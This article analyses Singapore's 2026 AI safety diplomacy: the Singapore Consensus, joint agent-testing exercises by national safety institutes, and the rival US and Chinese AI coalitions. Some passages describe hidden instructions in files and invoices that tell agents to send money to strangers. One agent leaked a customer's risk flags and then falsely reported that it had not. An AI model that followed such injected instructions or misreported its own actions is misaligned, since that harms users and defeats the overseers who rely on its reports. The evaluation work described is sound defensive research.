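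The organisers published *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* in July, and with it a companion report on AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement.

### Who was on the list

Both editions of the Consensus print contributors' names and affiliations, so the two meetings can be compared. SCAI (2025) lists 111 participants for the first, and the second report names about 120 people, including its committees and secretariat. The organisers counted 13 countries, up from 11. The table below counts everyone named in either report, in any role.

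| Type of body | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US laboratories | 11 | 6 |
| US federal bodies | 0 | 0 |
| Chinese companies | 0 | 5 |
| Chinese state-linked institutes | 5 | 7 |
| Other governments' safety institutes | 8 | 4 |

Some of the classifications are debatable. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but counts as American here because Google owns it. Scale AI, an American data company with one person on each list, does not count as a laboratory. The last row leaves out Singapore's own institute and the EU AI Office, which had one contributor each year. The lists name only people who contributed to the text, so an official could have attended without being listed.

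No US federal employee appears in either year. The closest to one in 2026 was Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a former senior official at NIST.

The number of people from American laboratories fell by almost half, possibly because the 2025 exchange coincided with a large conference in Singapore. Several of that year's eleven were probably in town for the conference. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all sent someone again. Of the companies on the 2025 list, only xAI is missing, and its one contributor, Dan Hendrycks, returned under his own organisation, the Center for AI Safety.

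Singapore should be more worried that none of the six laboratory contributors in 2026 had been on the 2025 list. The four people from the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes were also new. About 36 people appear on both lists, mostly academics, non-profit staff and Singaporean officials. All eight members of the first planning committee returned, including Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua.

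One version of the crisis argument is that people who have met in Singapore will be able to call each other when something goes wrong. The lists give some support to this for professors, but almost none for the laboratory staff who would handle an incident, since meeting a stranger from Alibaba once does not create much of a relationship. Two years is a short record, though, and a few returning participants in 2027 would improve it.

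Other governments' institutes also had fewer contributors overall. Britain went from three to one and Japan from two to one, while South Korea kept two. France's institute is no longer listed, though a researcher from Inria, the French national computing institute, is. India's Ministry of Electronics and IT took part for the first time. Official attendance fell among governments that say they still care about AI safety, though it would be a stretch to blame Washington for any of this.

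### The Chinese companies

No Chinese technology company was on the first list, but in 2026 Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance, Ant Group and the AI security company RealAI were all represented. The number of people from Tsinghua fell from eight to three. Altogether, Chinese institutions had 22 people on the list, up from 15.

The presence of Alibaba and ByteDance is probably the most important change in attendance. Both companies train large models, so a safety method that convinces their engineers has some chance of ending up in a product. A Tsinghua professor can recommend the same method but has no model of that scale to try it on. DeepSeek, whose R1 model brought Chinese AI wide attention in January 2025, is not on the list.

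The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) sent two people. CAICT is a research academy under the industry ministry, so its staff are much closer to officials than professors are. Another body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, started in February 2025 and calls itself China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Its Chinese name describes it as a network, so anyone representing it would probably be listed under their home institution, and the list cannot show whether anyone came on its behalf.

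CAICT's presence has moved the exchange closer to track 1.5 on the Chinese side, though it is still track 2 on the American side. A Chinese ministry can now get a first-hand account of the discussion from its own academy, whereas the Commerce Department would have to ask a company or read the report.

### Who wrote it

Chinese researchers had little to do with drafting the first Consensus. That changed in 2026:

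- The steering committee has 14 members. Five come from Chinese institutions, four from American ones, three from Singapore and two from Mila in Canada. In 2025 the figures were two, three, one and two.
- Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory, has one of the new Chinese seats. Andrew Yao, now listed under the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, has another, and Brian Tse of the consultancy Concordia AI has the third.
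- Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI is one of three lead writers, with Stephen Casper, now at Harvard, and Sören Mindermann, now at Cambridge.
- Concordia AI also supplied a second writing coordinator, Kwan Yee Ng, and two of the seven members of the secretariat.

Singapore knew Concordia AI well by then. According to SGInnovate's *Frontier AI Safety in 2026*, the consultancy held an event there in January 2026 with IMDA's support, and the programme included a presentation of Shanghai AI Lab's framework for managing frontier risks.

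This could be read as tilting the report towards Beijing. A state-backed laboratory helps to steer the exchange, a Chinese consultancy helps to write the report and run the exchange, and the US government has no representative there. An American official who already distrusts international AI meetings would need little more than that to dismiss the result.

The text does not support this story very well. If Chinese contributors had been protecting national interests, it would most likely show in the research on tracking AI chips and the criticism of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and which Chinese companies release in large numbers. But the text retains the 2025 research on monitoring where computing power goes, "both legal and illegal", and states bluntly how easily users can strip the safeguards from open-weight models.

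Washington might read one sentence in the new edition as slanted. In the conclusion, which the first edition did not have, the contributors write that framing AI progress "as an adversarial race between global powers" serves no nation's population. That claim is awkward for a US administration whose policy is to win the race, and convenient for China, which is in second place. But many of the American and Canadian contributors have been saying the same for years, so there is little need to attribute it to Chinese influence.

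The Future of Life Institute's involvement matters at least as much to how Washington will receive the report. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns for tight limits on the most powerful AI, and seven of its people are on the 2026 list, including Max Tegmark on the steering committee, one writing coordinator and a member of the secretariat. Kratsios dismissed "so-called existential risk" as an ideological fixation, so he might object to these campaigners before he objected to the participants from Shanghai.

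A larger Chinese role also helps because Beijing would find it harder to treat the list of priorities as somebody else's document when the head of Shanghai AI Lab sat on the steering committee. It could easily do so with a list that Americans, Canadians and Singaporeans wrote and Chinese scientists then commented on.

### Resilience and open-weight models

In 2025 "societal resilience" was a subsection of the control area. In 2026 it became the fourth research area, alongside risk assessment, development and control. The contributors say they made it a separate area because misuse and malfunctions have grown despite efforts to prevent them, so societies also have to prepare for failures.

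For biological weapons, prevention means stopping models from helping anyone make them, while resilience means assuming that some model will help and making that help less useful, for instance by screening commercial orders for synthetic DNA. For cyberattacks, resilience means finding and patching vulnerabilities faster than attackers can use them. The contributors write that government preparation for AI-enabled terrorism may be particularly crucial "in the coming months", which is unusually urgent for a list of research topics.

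The contributors also place monitoring AI use across society in this area, including use the public never sees. Developers run their most capable models internally first, without outside oversight, and increasingly use them to build and check the next ones. The contributors want ways to measure how far AI development has been automated, and secure systems that would alert outside authorities when internal use crosses a regulatory threshold.

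Open-weight models illustrate why resilience moved up. The contributors estimate that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Once the parameters are public, a user can switch off the filter or retrain the model, and nobody can recall the copies.

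Three lines of research might help:

- *Filtering the training data*, so that the model never learns the dangerous material. In an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues in 2025, removing text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the subject as methods applied after the initial training.
- *Unlearning*, which means suppressing knowledge the model already has. The best methods so far hold out for only a few hundred steps of hostile retraining.
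- *Testing for the worst case*, in which the tester deliberately retrains the model for harm before release to see what an attacker could get out of it. Few developers do this.

The contributors do not call for a ban on open weights. They note that open models spread power more widely and make safety research easier, and that closed models can concentrate power.

The Chinese companies' attendance matters most here. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic build excellent safeguards against biological misuse, and six months later another company publishes a model of similar ability that anyone can retrain. The safeguards would have protected the world for six months. American laboratories therefore have a direct interest in how Alibaba filters its training data. The contributors list these filters as an area of mutual interest, because they are easy to share and no developer gains from having the harmful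 material in its data. Developers' interests overlap more clearly on filtering than on the aviation-style cooperation that the 2025 text relied on.

The new edition also partly addresses the complaint that the first list was too broad to count as priorities. It identifies research that has become more urgent since 2025, such as tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and sorts the research into seven policy areas, from cyber misuse to mental health. A funder could do more with this than with the 2025 survey. But it still includes no budgets and names no topic that deserves less money, and the contributors admit they don't all agree on how to rank the objectives.

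### Ten principles for AI agents

The 2025 meeting covered only research, but the companion report also covers what companies should do when they build and use agents. It draws on input from developers and on governance frameworks in the United States, China, Singapore and the EU. Its ten principles are easiest to understand through an example, such as an agent that pays a company's invoices.

Three principles concern design. *Least privilege* means the agent gets only the access it needs, so it can prepare a payment but cannot change a supplier's bank details. *Traceable identity* means the bank can tell which agent sent an instruction and on whose behalf. *Auditability* means keeping records that let someone later reconstruct what happened.

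The next three concern testing and launch. *Validated deployment* requires evidence that the agent works in realistic conditions before it handles real money. *Adversarial resilience* means it withstands attacks, such as an invoice with hidden text telling it to pay someone else. *Multi-agent stability* matters when the supplier also has an agent, because two systems that behave well separately can cause problems when they interact.

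The last four apply while the agent is running. *Runtime assurance* is continuous checking that the agent stays within its limits, and *interruptibility* means somebody can stop it mid-task. *Legibility* means a person can follow what it is doing and why. *Human oversight* means people remain responsible and have a real chance to step in, perhaps by approving every payment above a certain sum.

A good computer security department would recognise most of these principles. Some can already be applied with tools that work across different companies' systems, but managing groups of agents, or agents built from many suppliers' parts, is still a research problem.

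Agent safety was still a shrewd choice of subject. Companies want to sell agents that customers hesitate to trust, so developers have a commercial reason to discuss agent safety that they do not have for loss of control. The subject also suits American policy unusually well, because a US official could discuss least privilege without mentioning existential risk. CAISI has its own initiative on standards for AI agents, which the contributors cite when they discuss common protocols.

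### Funding and follow-up

At the opening on 18 May, digital minister Josephine Teo said she was encouraged by "offers of funding to support the global research projects prioritised through the Consensus" (Teo, 2026, *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*). She hoped the projects would move participants "from dialogue to action".

She named no funder, sum or project, and the summary and conclusion of the July report are no more specific. Schmidt Sciences and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, the two funders with people on the first list, are not on the second, though their absence is little evidence of who made the offers. Grants take months to arrange and are not always announced, so it would be unfair to conclude by autumn 2026 that the offers had failed. But an offer alone does not yet meet the standard of somebody doing something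 they would not otherwise have done.

Teo also said the UN Development Programme (UNDP) was working with IMDA and the Singapore AI Safety Hub, a local organisation for safety researchers, to connect the discussions with the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Robert Opp of the UNDP is among the contributors. The timing was good because the Dialogue held its first session in Geneva in July, the same month as the new Consensus.

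It is unclear how much of the Consensus reached delegates at the Dialogue in Geneva. Its summary and conclusion do not mention the Dialogue. Delegates also had their own scientific advice. According to Tanner and colleagues, the first report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI informed the session. A list of research priorities from Singapore would have had to add something to that report.

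Singapore's own activity is the easiest to find. In the same speech the minister announced a programme to accredit independent AI testers, which fits the Consensus's emphasis on outside evaluation, but the government must have planned it before the meeting. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report* (red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses) appears on a page that also describes the new Consensus. Both documents discuss AI agents, but the institute does not claim that one led to the other.

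Incident reporting is the best candidate for follow-through. Both exchanges identified shared reporting of serious AI incidents as an area of mutual interest. On 28 October 2026, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international pilot for such reporting at a virtual leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). He argued that lessons from serious incidents should not stay within one country or company.

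The exchange may have given the idea to Wong, or at least to the civil servants who prepared it. IMDA helped run both meetings and would have known the proposal well. But nothing on the record connects the exchange to the pilot, and that summer's AI agent incidents were reason enough for it. Even if there was a connection, Singapore would be using its own output. There would be much better evidence of the exchange's influence if a government that had no part in organising the ISE joined the scheme and cited the Consensus as its reason.

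### What the missing American officials cost

A supporter of the exchange would say it has held up. Washington spent the year between the two meetings attacking multilateral safety work, but five of the leading American laboratories still sent people to Singapore. On this view, those are the people who matter for technical research. If an Anthropic researcher learns a better way to catch a model that behaves well only when observed, Anthropic can start using it the following week. A CAISI official with the same idea would have to persuade a company to adopt it, because the centre's agreements with developers are voluntary.

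The absence of American officials may have helped. CAISI's duties include assessing adversaries' AI systems and looking for backdoors in them, and Washington put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019. An engineer from Huawei or Alibaba could reasonably be more guarded with a CAISI evaluator present. This is speculation, but the Chinese companies first appeared at a meeting with no American official on the list. There had been none in 2025 either, so it is hard to say that Singapore lost anything.

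However, laboratories cannot change chip export rules, share classified knowledge about biological weapons or promise that the United States will warn China about a dangerous incident. Contributors also speak only for themselves, so strictly speaking the laboratories have not agreed to anything.

This mattered less in 2025, when the list was mostly about how to build and test models. Much of what the contributors gave higher priority in 2026 requires government action. Somebody has to receive the incident reports, screen the DNA orders and set the thresholds above which a developer must disclose its internal use of AI. In their conclusion, the contributors call technical solutions "far from sufficient" and ask policymakers to build the reporting systems that researchers need. The US government, which most of the leading developers answer to, had no visible part in writing these priorities.

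The exchange still depends on Washington's permission, which weakens the claim that it survives without Washington. American laboratories sell to the federal government and depend on it for export licences and much else. If a senior official indicated that sending staff to meet Huawei in Singapore looked bad, some of the six would probably stay at home. The administration has apparently not done that, and it may approve of the exchange or may not have noticed it.

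The ISE looks stronger as a meeting of researchers than anyone could reasonably have expected after Paris, and the arrival of the Chinese companies more than makes up for the smaller American contingent. But its research is at greater risk of going unused than in 2025, because the agenda has moved towards things that only governments can do and the US government, the most important one, is staying away.

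Singapore's diplomacy may make it harder to bring in American officials. In September 2026, Wong and more than 20 other leaders issued a statement calling for mandatory testing before release and asking UN members to explore an international institution for frontier AI, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. Singapore was the only Asian country involved, and neither the United States nor China took part, The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports. Days later, Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan told the UN General Assembly that countries should consider a framework convention on AI safeguards, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*.

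These proposals are close to what Kratsios has said the United States totally rejects. They come from the prime minister and the foreign minister rather than IMDA, and the ISE still excludes policy research, but a Washington official who has to approve a trip to Singapore may not distinguish the ministers' proposals from the exchange. In the same speech, Balakrishnan also suggested that countries that disagree about governance could start with scientific cooperation, including comparable testing methods. CAISI could take part in that under its present mandate, and the work on AI agents would be the simplest place to start.

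## Joint testing by national AI safety institutes

American and Singaporean officials compare testing methods through a network of government institutes that has continued despite the US turn away from AI safety. The network now has a narrower name and agenda, and China has never been a member.

### From San Francisco to San Diego

US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the US government hosted its first meeting in San Francisco that November. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, which was the first chair. Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* called China "notable by its absence", since it had attended the Bletchley summit a year earlier. China also had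 no obvious body to send, because the China AI Safety and Development Association started three months after the San Francisco meeting.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) describes the founding institutes as "technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety". They planned to research the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, conduct joint tests, develop shared ways of interpreting the results, and help other countries that wanted to take part. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* reports that they also agreed on six qualities of a good risk assessment, including being comprehensive and reproducible.

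The members met again in San Diego in the first week of December 2025, alongside the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* is dated 9 December, though MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) dates the British statement to 8 December.

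Neither the British announcement nor the American account of the meeting names a government that asked for the change. The British announcement attributes it to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The United States is the more obvious candidate, because it had removed "safety" from its institute's name in June and hosted the San Diego meeting, but Britain is also plausible, because it had dropped the word too and became the network's coordinator at that meeting. Singapore, South Korea and Canada still call their bodies AI safety institutes.

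### How a joint test works

Joint testing is a way for institutes to find out why their results differ. If one institute finds that a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and another finds that it refuses 70%, they may have asked different questions, used different settings, or disagreed about whether a warning followed by half an answer counts as a refusal.

The institutes first agree on a set of tasks and on what counts as a pass. They then run the tasks on the same models, either in one place or separately. People score some of the responses, but they cannot read them all, so another AI model (the "judge") scores responses as well. The institutes then compare the scores and try to trace each difference to its cause, such as a bad translation, a software setting or a disagreement about what is harmful.

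American, British and Singaporean experts led the network's first exercise before the San Francisco meeting. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for its academic knowledge, its tendency to invent answers and its performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results.

Singapore led the second exercise, whose results came out in June 2025. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine of the ten members tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as violent crime, privacy and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages, with results within about 10 to 15% of those in English. In Malay, Cantonese and several other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning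 and then supplied part of the harmful instructions anyway. A judge that looks for a warning could easily score such an answer as safe.

### The test of AI agents

The third exercise was the network's largest. The members published it on 17 July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain.

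Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes gave two AI agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some requests were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed if it refused. Others were innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. In a third group, the agent could cause harm by accident, as when a user asked it to post some tweets and one of them contained a password.

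The larger agent passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, averaging about 46%. The smaller one averaged about 23%. In the previous exercise, which tested only conversation, the best results were about 99%. The gap is large, but the comparison is rough because the models and tasks were different.

An agent could fail a task without doing harm, either by refusing an innocent request or by being unable to use its tools. Incompetence could also raise an agent's score. The Canadian team found that attacks hidden in files worked less well in Farsi than in English, and concluded that the agents were worse at following Farsi instructions, including the attacker's. The team expects the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

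The two automated judges often disagreed with human scorers, one on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. In one task, the judges classified a request to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one as benign. They were usually more lenient than people, though stricter in Mandarin. An institute that relied on automatic scoring alone would therefore tend to overestimate how safe these agents were.

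Britain led the other part of the exercise, on cyberattacks. British, Australian and EU testers ran two open models as agents on 119 hacking puzzles, each of which required finding a hidden string of text. They varied one setting at a time, and most settings made little difference. Raising the amount of text an agent could process on each attempt from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words) produced almost no extra successes.

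The testers also found faults in their own test setup. On the easier set of puzzles, 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's showed signs of a technical problem. The instructions for one puzzle gave a file the wrong name, which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. The write-up also appears to contain a mistake. More randomness in the output hurt Model E according to the analysis, but Model F according to the list of key findings.

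Today's agents are far more capable than those of mid-2025, so the scores are now mostly of historical interest. The lessons about method are more useful now, because a misnamed file can still make any model look harmless.

### Data leaks in Singapore and South Korea

The third exercise led directly to another project. Participants had noticed that agents sometimes mishandled sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them, so the Singaporean and South Korean institutes investigated. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026) reports the results. This is better evidence that findings get used than anything that has followed from the Singapore Consensus, though the institutes that used them were themselves members of the network.

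Each institute wrote six scenarios based on ordinary office work. In one, the agent prepares welcome emails for new employees from their predecessors' files, which also contain passwords and health information. In another, it copies software settings from a private repository to a public one and must leave out the access keys. The institutes agreed on the scoring criteria and the judge, but each built its own testing system. Each then ran all 12 scenarios ten times on each of three agents, for a total of 720 runs between them.

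The table gives the share of runs in which the agent did the whole job correctly and handled all the data safely.

| Agent and scenarios | Singapore's runs | South Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, Singapore's scenarios | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Model B, Singapore's scenarios | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Model C, Singapore's scenarios | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Model A, South Korea's scenarios | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Model B, South Korea's scenarios | 36.4% | 31.7% |
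| Model C, South Korea's scenarios | 19.2% | 18.3% |

The agents met at least 80% of the individual safety criteria in every row, but missing even one criterion failed the whole run. In one refund case, an agent reminded itself not to tell the customer about the internal risk flags on their account, but listed them in its message anyway. It then recorded in its final report that it had not revealed them, so anyone who checked only that report would have missed the leak.

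In five of the six pairs in the table, the two institutes' scores are within five percentage points of each other. Each score comes from 50 to 60 runs, so chance could easily produce gaps of that size. Baek and colleagues take the differences as a sign of how hard such tests are to reproduce, but the table looks more encouraging than that.

The exception is Model B on Singapore's scenarios, where it scored 58% at one institute and 35% at the other. Model B made more task mistakes on the South Korean system, but it was fully safe in nearly every run at both institutes, so safety does not explain the gap. Singapore's agent conversed with a simulated user, while South Korea's had to call the user as a tool. The institutes also set different limits on run length and used different mixes of real and simulated online services. Because all of these varied at once, it is impossible to tell from the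 scores which difference mattered.

The two institutes could still reach the same practical conclusion from different numbers. In one of Singapore's scenarios, a pushy customer with a delayed laptop demands the supplier's name and prices. Models A and C met 43% and 47% of the safety criteria in Singapore's runs, and 58% and 57% in South Korea's. Model B met all of them in both, so a company choosing a customer service agent would have picked it based on either institute's results.

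### What CAISI has done since June 2025

The United States helped lead the first joint exercise, but no US body is listed as a participant in the second or third. It contributed indirectly to the third, because the testers used CAISI's version of one of the two sets of hacking puzzles.

CAISI has been more active in writing guidance. It hosted the San Diego meeting, and in February 2026 the members published what they had agreed there. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists sensible and fairly basic practices. Evaluators should state what they are testing before they start, describe their methods so that others can repeat the test, estimate their uncertainty, and consider more than one language.

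CAISI's parent agency, NIST, explained the centre's role to an American audience on 13 February in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). It said CAISI's aims in the network are to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". NIST also credits CAISI with founding the network in November 2024, although the centre took that name only seven months later.

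The members of the network, now called NAAIMES, completed their first guidance document when they met in Seoul in July 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is written for independent testers. It builds "most notably" on NIST AI 800-2, CAISI's own draft on the subject, and repeatedly refers readers to that draft. UK AISI's account of the meeting, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), still lists the United States as a member but does not name the governments that attended.

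CAISI has mostly stopped appearing in joint tests, but its work has become the starting point for other countries' guidance. This fits its mandate, which includes helping the United States dominate international AI standards. The other members are still better off than if the United States had left, because many of the models they want to test are American.

### Why measurement outlasted the politics

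Many officials who dislike the phrase "AI safety" still want to know what a model can do. A defence ministry, for example, wants to know whether a model can help someone break into a power grid. The US institute set up a taskforce on such questions with the defence and energy departments and the National Security Agency around the time of the network's first meeting in 2024. US interest in these questions did not need to change under a new president.

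Trade gives governments another reason to test jointly. A company that sells the same model in ten countries would rather pass one test than ten, and in 2024 the US Commerce Department hoped the network would prevent "a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation". That aim also fits the Trump administration's priorities. Buyers benefit too, because a ministry or a bank can compare two products only if the testers measured them in the same way. The British government now presents the network largely as a way to build enough trust for people to adopt AI.

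On this argument, measurement work survives a change of government because it is useful to the next government too. The US administration rejects global governance and left the World Health Organization, yet it still sent people to San Diego to discuss how to report uncertainty in test results. That is fairly strong evidence, but the US may simply have had no reason to leave the network. Staying in requires almost nothing, since members meet alongside conferences their experts would attend anyway and the network's guidance is not binding.

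### What the network stopped discussing

A critic would say that the network survived by dropping every question that divides governments, and its own documents give considerable support to that view. In 2024 the members planned to develop shared ways of interpreting tests, but in 2026 they excluded the interpretation of results from their guidance. Two institutes that follow the guidance should get the same score when they test a model on dangerous biology, but the guidance doesn't help them decide whether the developer should release the model.

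The members have also become less sure of the link between tests and harm. In San Francisco they agreed on what a good risk assessment looks like. But after San Diego they listed as an open question whether an evaluation should use a "risk model", an account of how the ability being tested could lead to real damage.

The guidance leaves out several kinds of test that matter a great deal for safety:

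- adversarial testing of a model's safeguards
- tests of AI agents
- studies of how much a model helps a person to do harm
- tests of how a model is inclined to behave, as opposed to what it is able to do

The last of these is the closest to the worry about loss of control that Washington finds least congenial.

There are innocent explanations for these omissions. The guidance is a first document for newcomers to testing, who will probably start with automatic question-and-answer tests. The members intend to work on agents next and may cover the other subjects later. Individual members had not lost interest in these subjects, since Singapore and South Korea published their study of agents a month before the guidance appeared.

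The critic is right about the network as a whole, though. Under the old name, its members ran three joint exercises in less than a year. The British accounts of the San Diego and Seoul meetings don't mention a fourth, and Singapore and South Korea did their study by themselves. The network has moved from testing models together to agreeing on how to test them, which is easier to sustain but gives governments less information.

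It is harder to show that the narrowing saved the network. Nine members tested agents for fraud and cyberattacks in mid-2025 without the United States, and no member left over it. They might have been able to continue such work under the new name, with CAISI free to skip any work it disliked.

### The network and the ISE

The ISE has the opposite gap, since its printed lists include Chinese experts but no US federal employee. Its organisers also differ. According to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026), the Future of Life Institute and Concordia AI supported the 2026 exchange. It is hard to imagine CAISI accepting either as a partner in a government network.

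China's absence limits what the network can achieve. A risk threshold shared by American and Chinese laboratories would need a common test, and the network's purpose is to produce common tests. Its members can test Chinese open-weight models without permission, and they have run tests in Mandarin. But no Chinese institute has checked their methods or has any particular reason to accept their results. China is unlikely to be invited soon, given CAISI's stated aim of countering authoritarian influence.

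The network and the ISE therefore cannot replace each other. Singapore is active in both, sometimes through the same people. Vanessa Wilfred and Lee Wan Sie of IMDA helped write the first Consensus and contributed to the second and third joint exercises. They know from experience which parts of a test go wrong, which is useful in a meeting with Chinese engineers.

Singapore has already done some testing with a Chinese partner, Concordia AI, which was a partner institute in its 2026 red-teaming challenge along with bodies from Brunei, Cambodia, India and Indonesia (IMDA, 2026). A larger project would need care, because CAISI could object if Singapore shared the network's unpublished work with a Chinese institute. It could reasonably start with the 12 data-leak scenarios, which contain nothing about weapons and use a method the two institutes have already published. Chinese and American banks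 also have equal reason to want agents that keep customers' details private.

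## Singapore between Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The United States and China, the two countries whose researchers Singapore most needs at its meetings, now lead rival AI coalitions. Singapore helped found the American-led coalition, Pax Silica, in December 2025. China has invited Singapore to join its World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), but American officials have drafted a letter warning countries that they cannot belong to both. How Singapore responds is the most direct test of whether a host can stay acceptable to both sides.

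### What Pax Silica asks of its members

The United States created Pax Silica to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and models. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF, lists seven founding signatories: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. It counts 25 signatories by August 2026, one more than the Singaporean press reports.

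The declaration is non-binding and sets up no council, budget or voting rules. NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* reprints the full text, in which the signatories stress coordinated enforcement of their policies to keep sensitive technology from "countries or entities of concern". They also seek to build only "trusted" networks and data centres, free from those countries' control. The text names no country, but Simanjuntak (2026), writing for the Asia Society Policy Institute, thinks it heavily implies China.

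Singapore explained its signature mostly in commercial terms, with the digital ministry citing investment and new opportunities for companies (The Straits Times, *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain*). Anant Shivraj of Boston Consulting Group told Fortune (2025) that the first wave of members was more about countries that could anchor "long-term control, governance, and security" in AI, which may explain why Singapore was the only Southeast Asian founder. The Philippines got a 4,000-acre industrial zone after joining in April 2026, but Singapore's own gains are harder to identify.

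On 15 November 2026 Singapore signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, alongside the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the State Department's release, and Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) confirms the list of signatories. Singapore chose to sign that day when it could have waited. Fewer than half of Pax Silica's members signed then, and American officials expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to follow within a week.

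The new declaration defines what the signatories want to protect. "Sensitive technologies" include software and knowledge that would give "hostile actors" a meaningful military or intelligence advantage. "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, which matters to Singapore because its port is one of the world's busiest. The signatories call themselves "aligned partners" and propose five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure logistics hubs, and the security and resilience of AI. The text uses the Trump administration's term "super intelligence" throughout, but a footnote explains that for some participants this means artificial intelligence, apparently because at least one of them wanted to join without adopting the term.

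The definition of sensitive technologies could cause problems for the ISE, where people from rival countries exchange knowledge about how to test and secure AI. Most of that knowledge is public or soon will be, so the definition would not cover it. But it might cover techniques for drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities, which the ISE's contributors already considered sensitive to share. The working group on security could also give American officials a place to discuss the ISE's subjects with Singapore without Chinese researchers present.

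### WAICO and China's case for it

WAICO is the more formal of the two because it rests on a treaty. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation, headquartered in Shanghai, to promote cooperation on AI and its global governance. Representatives of 29 countries signed on 16 July 2026. The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Venezuela, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Five signatories belong to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN): Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar.

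Representatives of Brunei and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). That brought the total to seven of ASEAN's 11 members, all except Singapore, the Philippines, Thailand and Timor-Leste. By 12 August China's foreign minister counted 38 founding states. None is in the G7 or the European Union. Many founders still had to ratify the treaty, and China's legislature did so in November, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), a self-published article that quotes a foreign ministry spokesman.

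Anna Sytnik, a member of a Russian expert council on the BRICS countries, explains the terms of the WAICO treaty in *Интеллектуальное большинство* ("The Intellectual Majority"). Any state can join. Each member has one vote on the council, which decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Members pay annual contributions and settle disputes by consultation, without compulsory arbitration. The treaty does not bar members from joining Pax Silica.

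So the binding treaty would require little of Singapore, mainly money and attendance, while the non-binding declarations call for it to help keep technology away from unnamed adversaries. Whether an agreement is legally binding is therefore a poor guide to how far membership would commit a country to one side.

China presents WAICO as a way to give poorer countries access to AI and a say in its rules. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping described it as an answer to the call of the Global South. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the same conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Xi also warned against stretching the idea of national security to cover AI, which The Business Times' *Waico* interprets as a rebuke to Washington.

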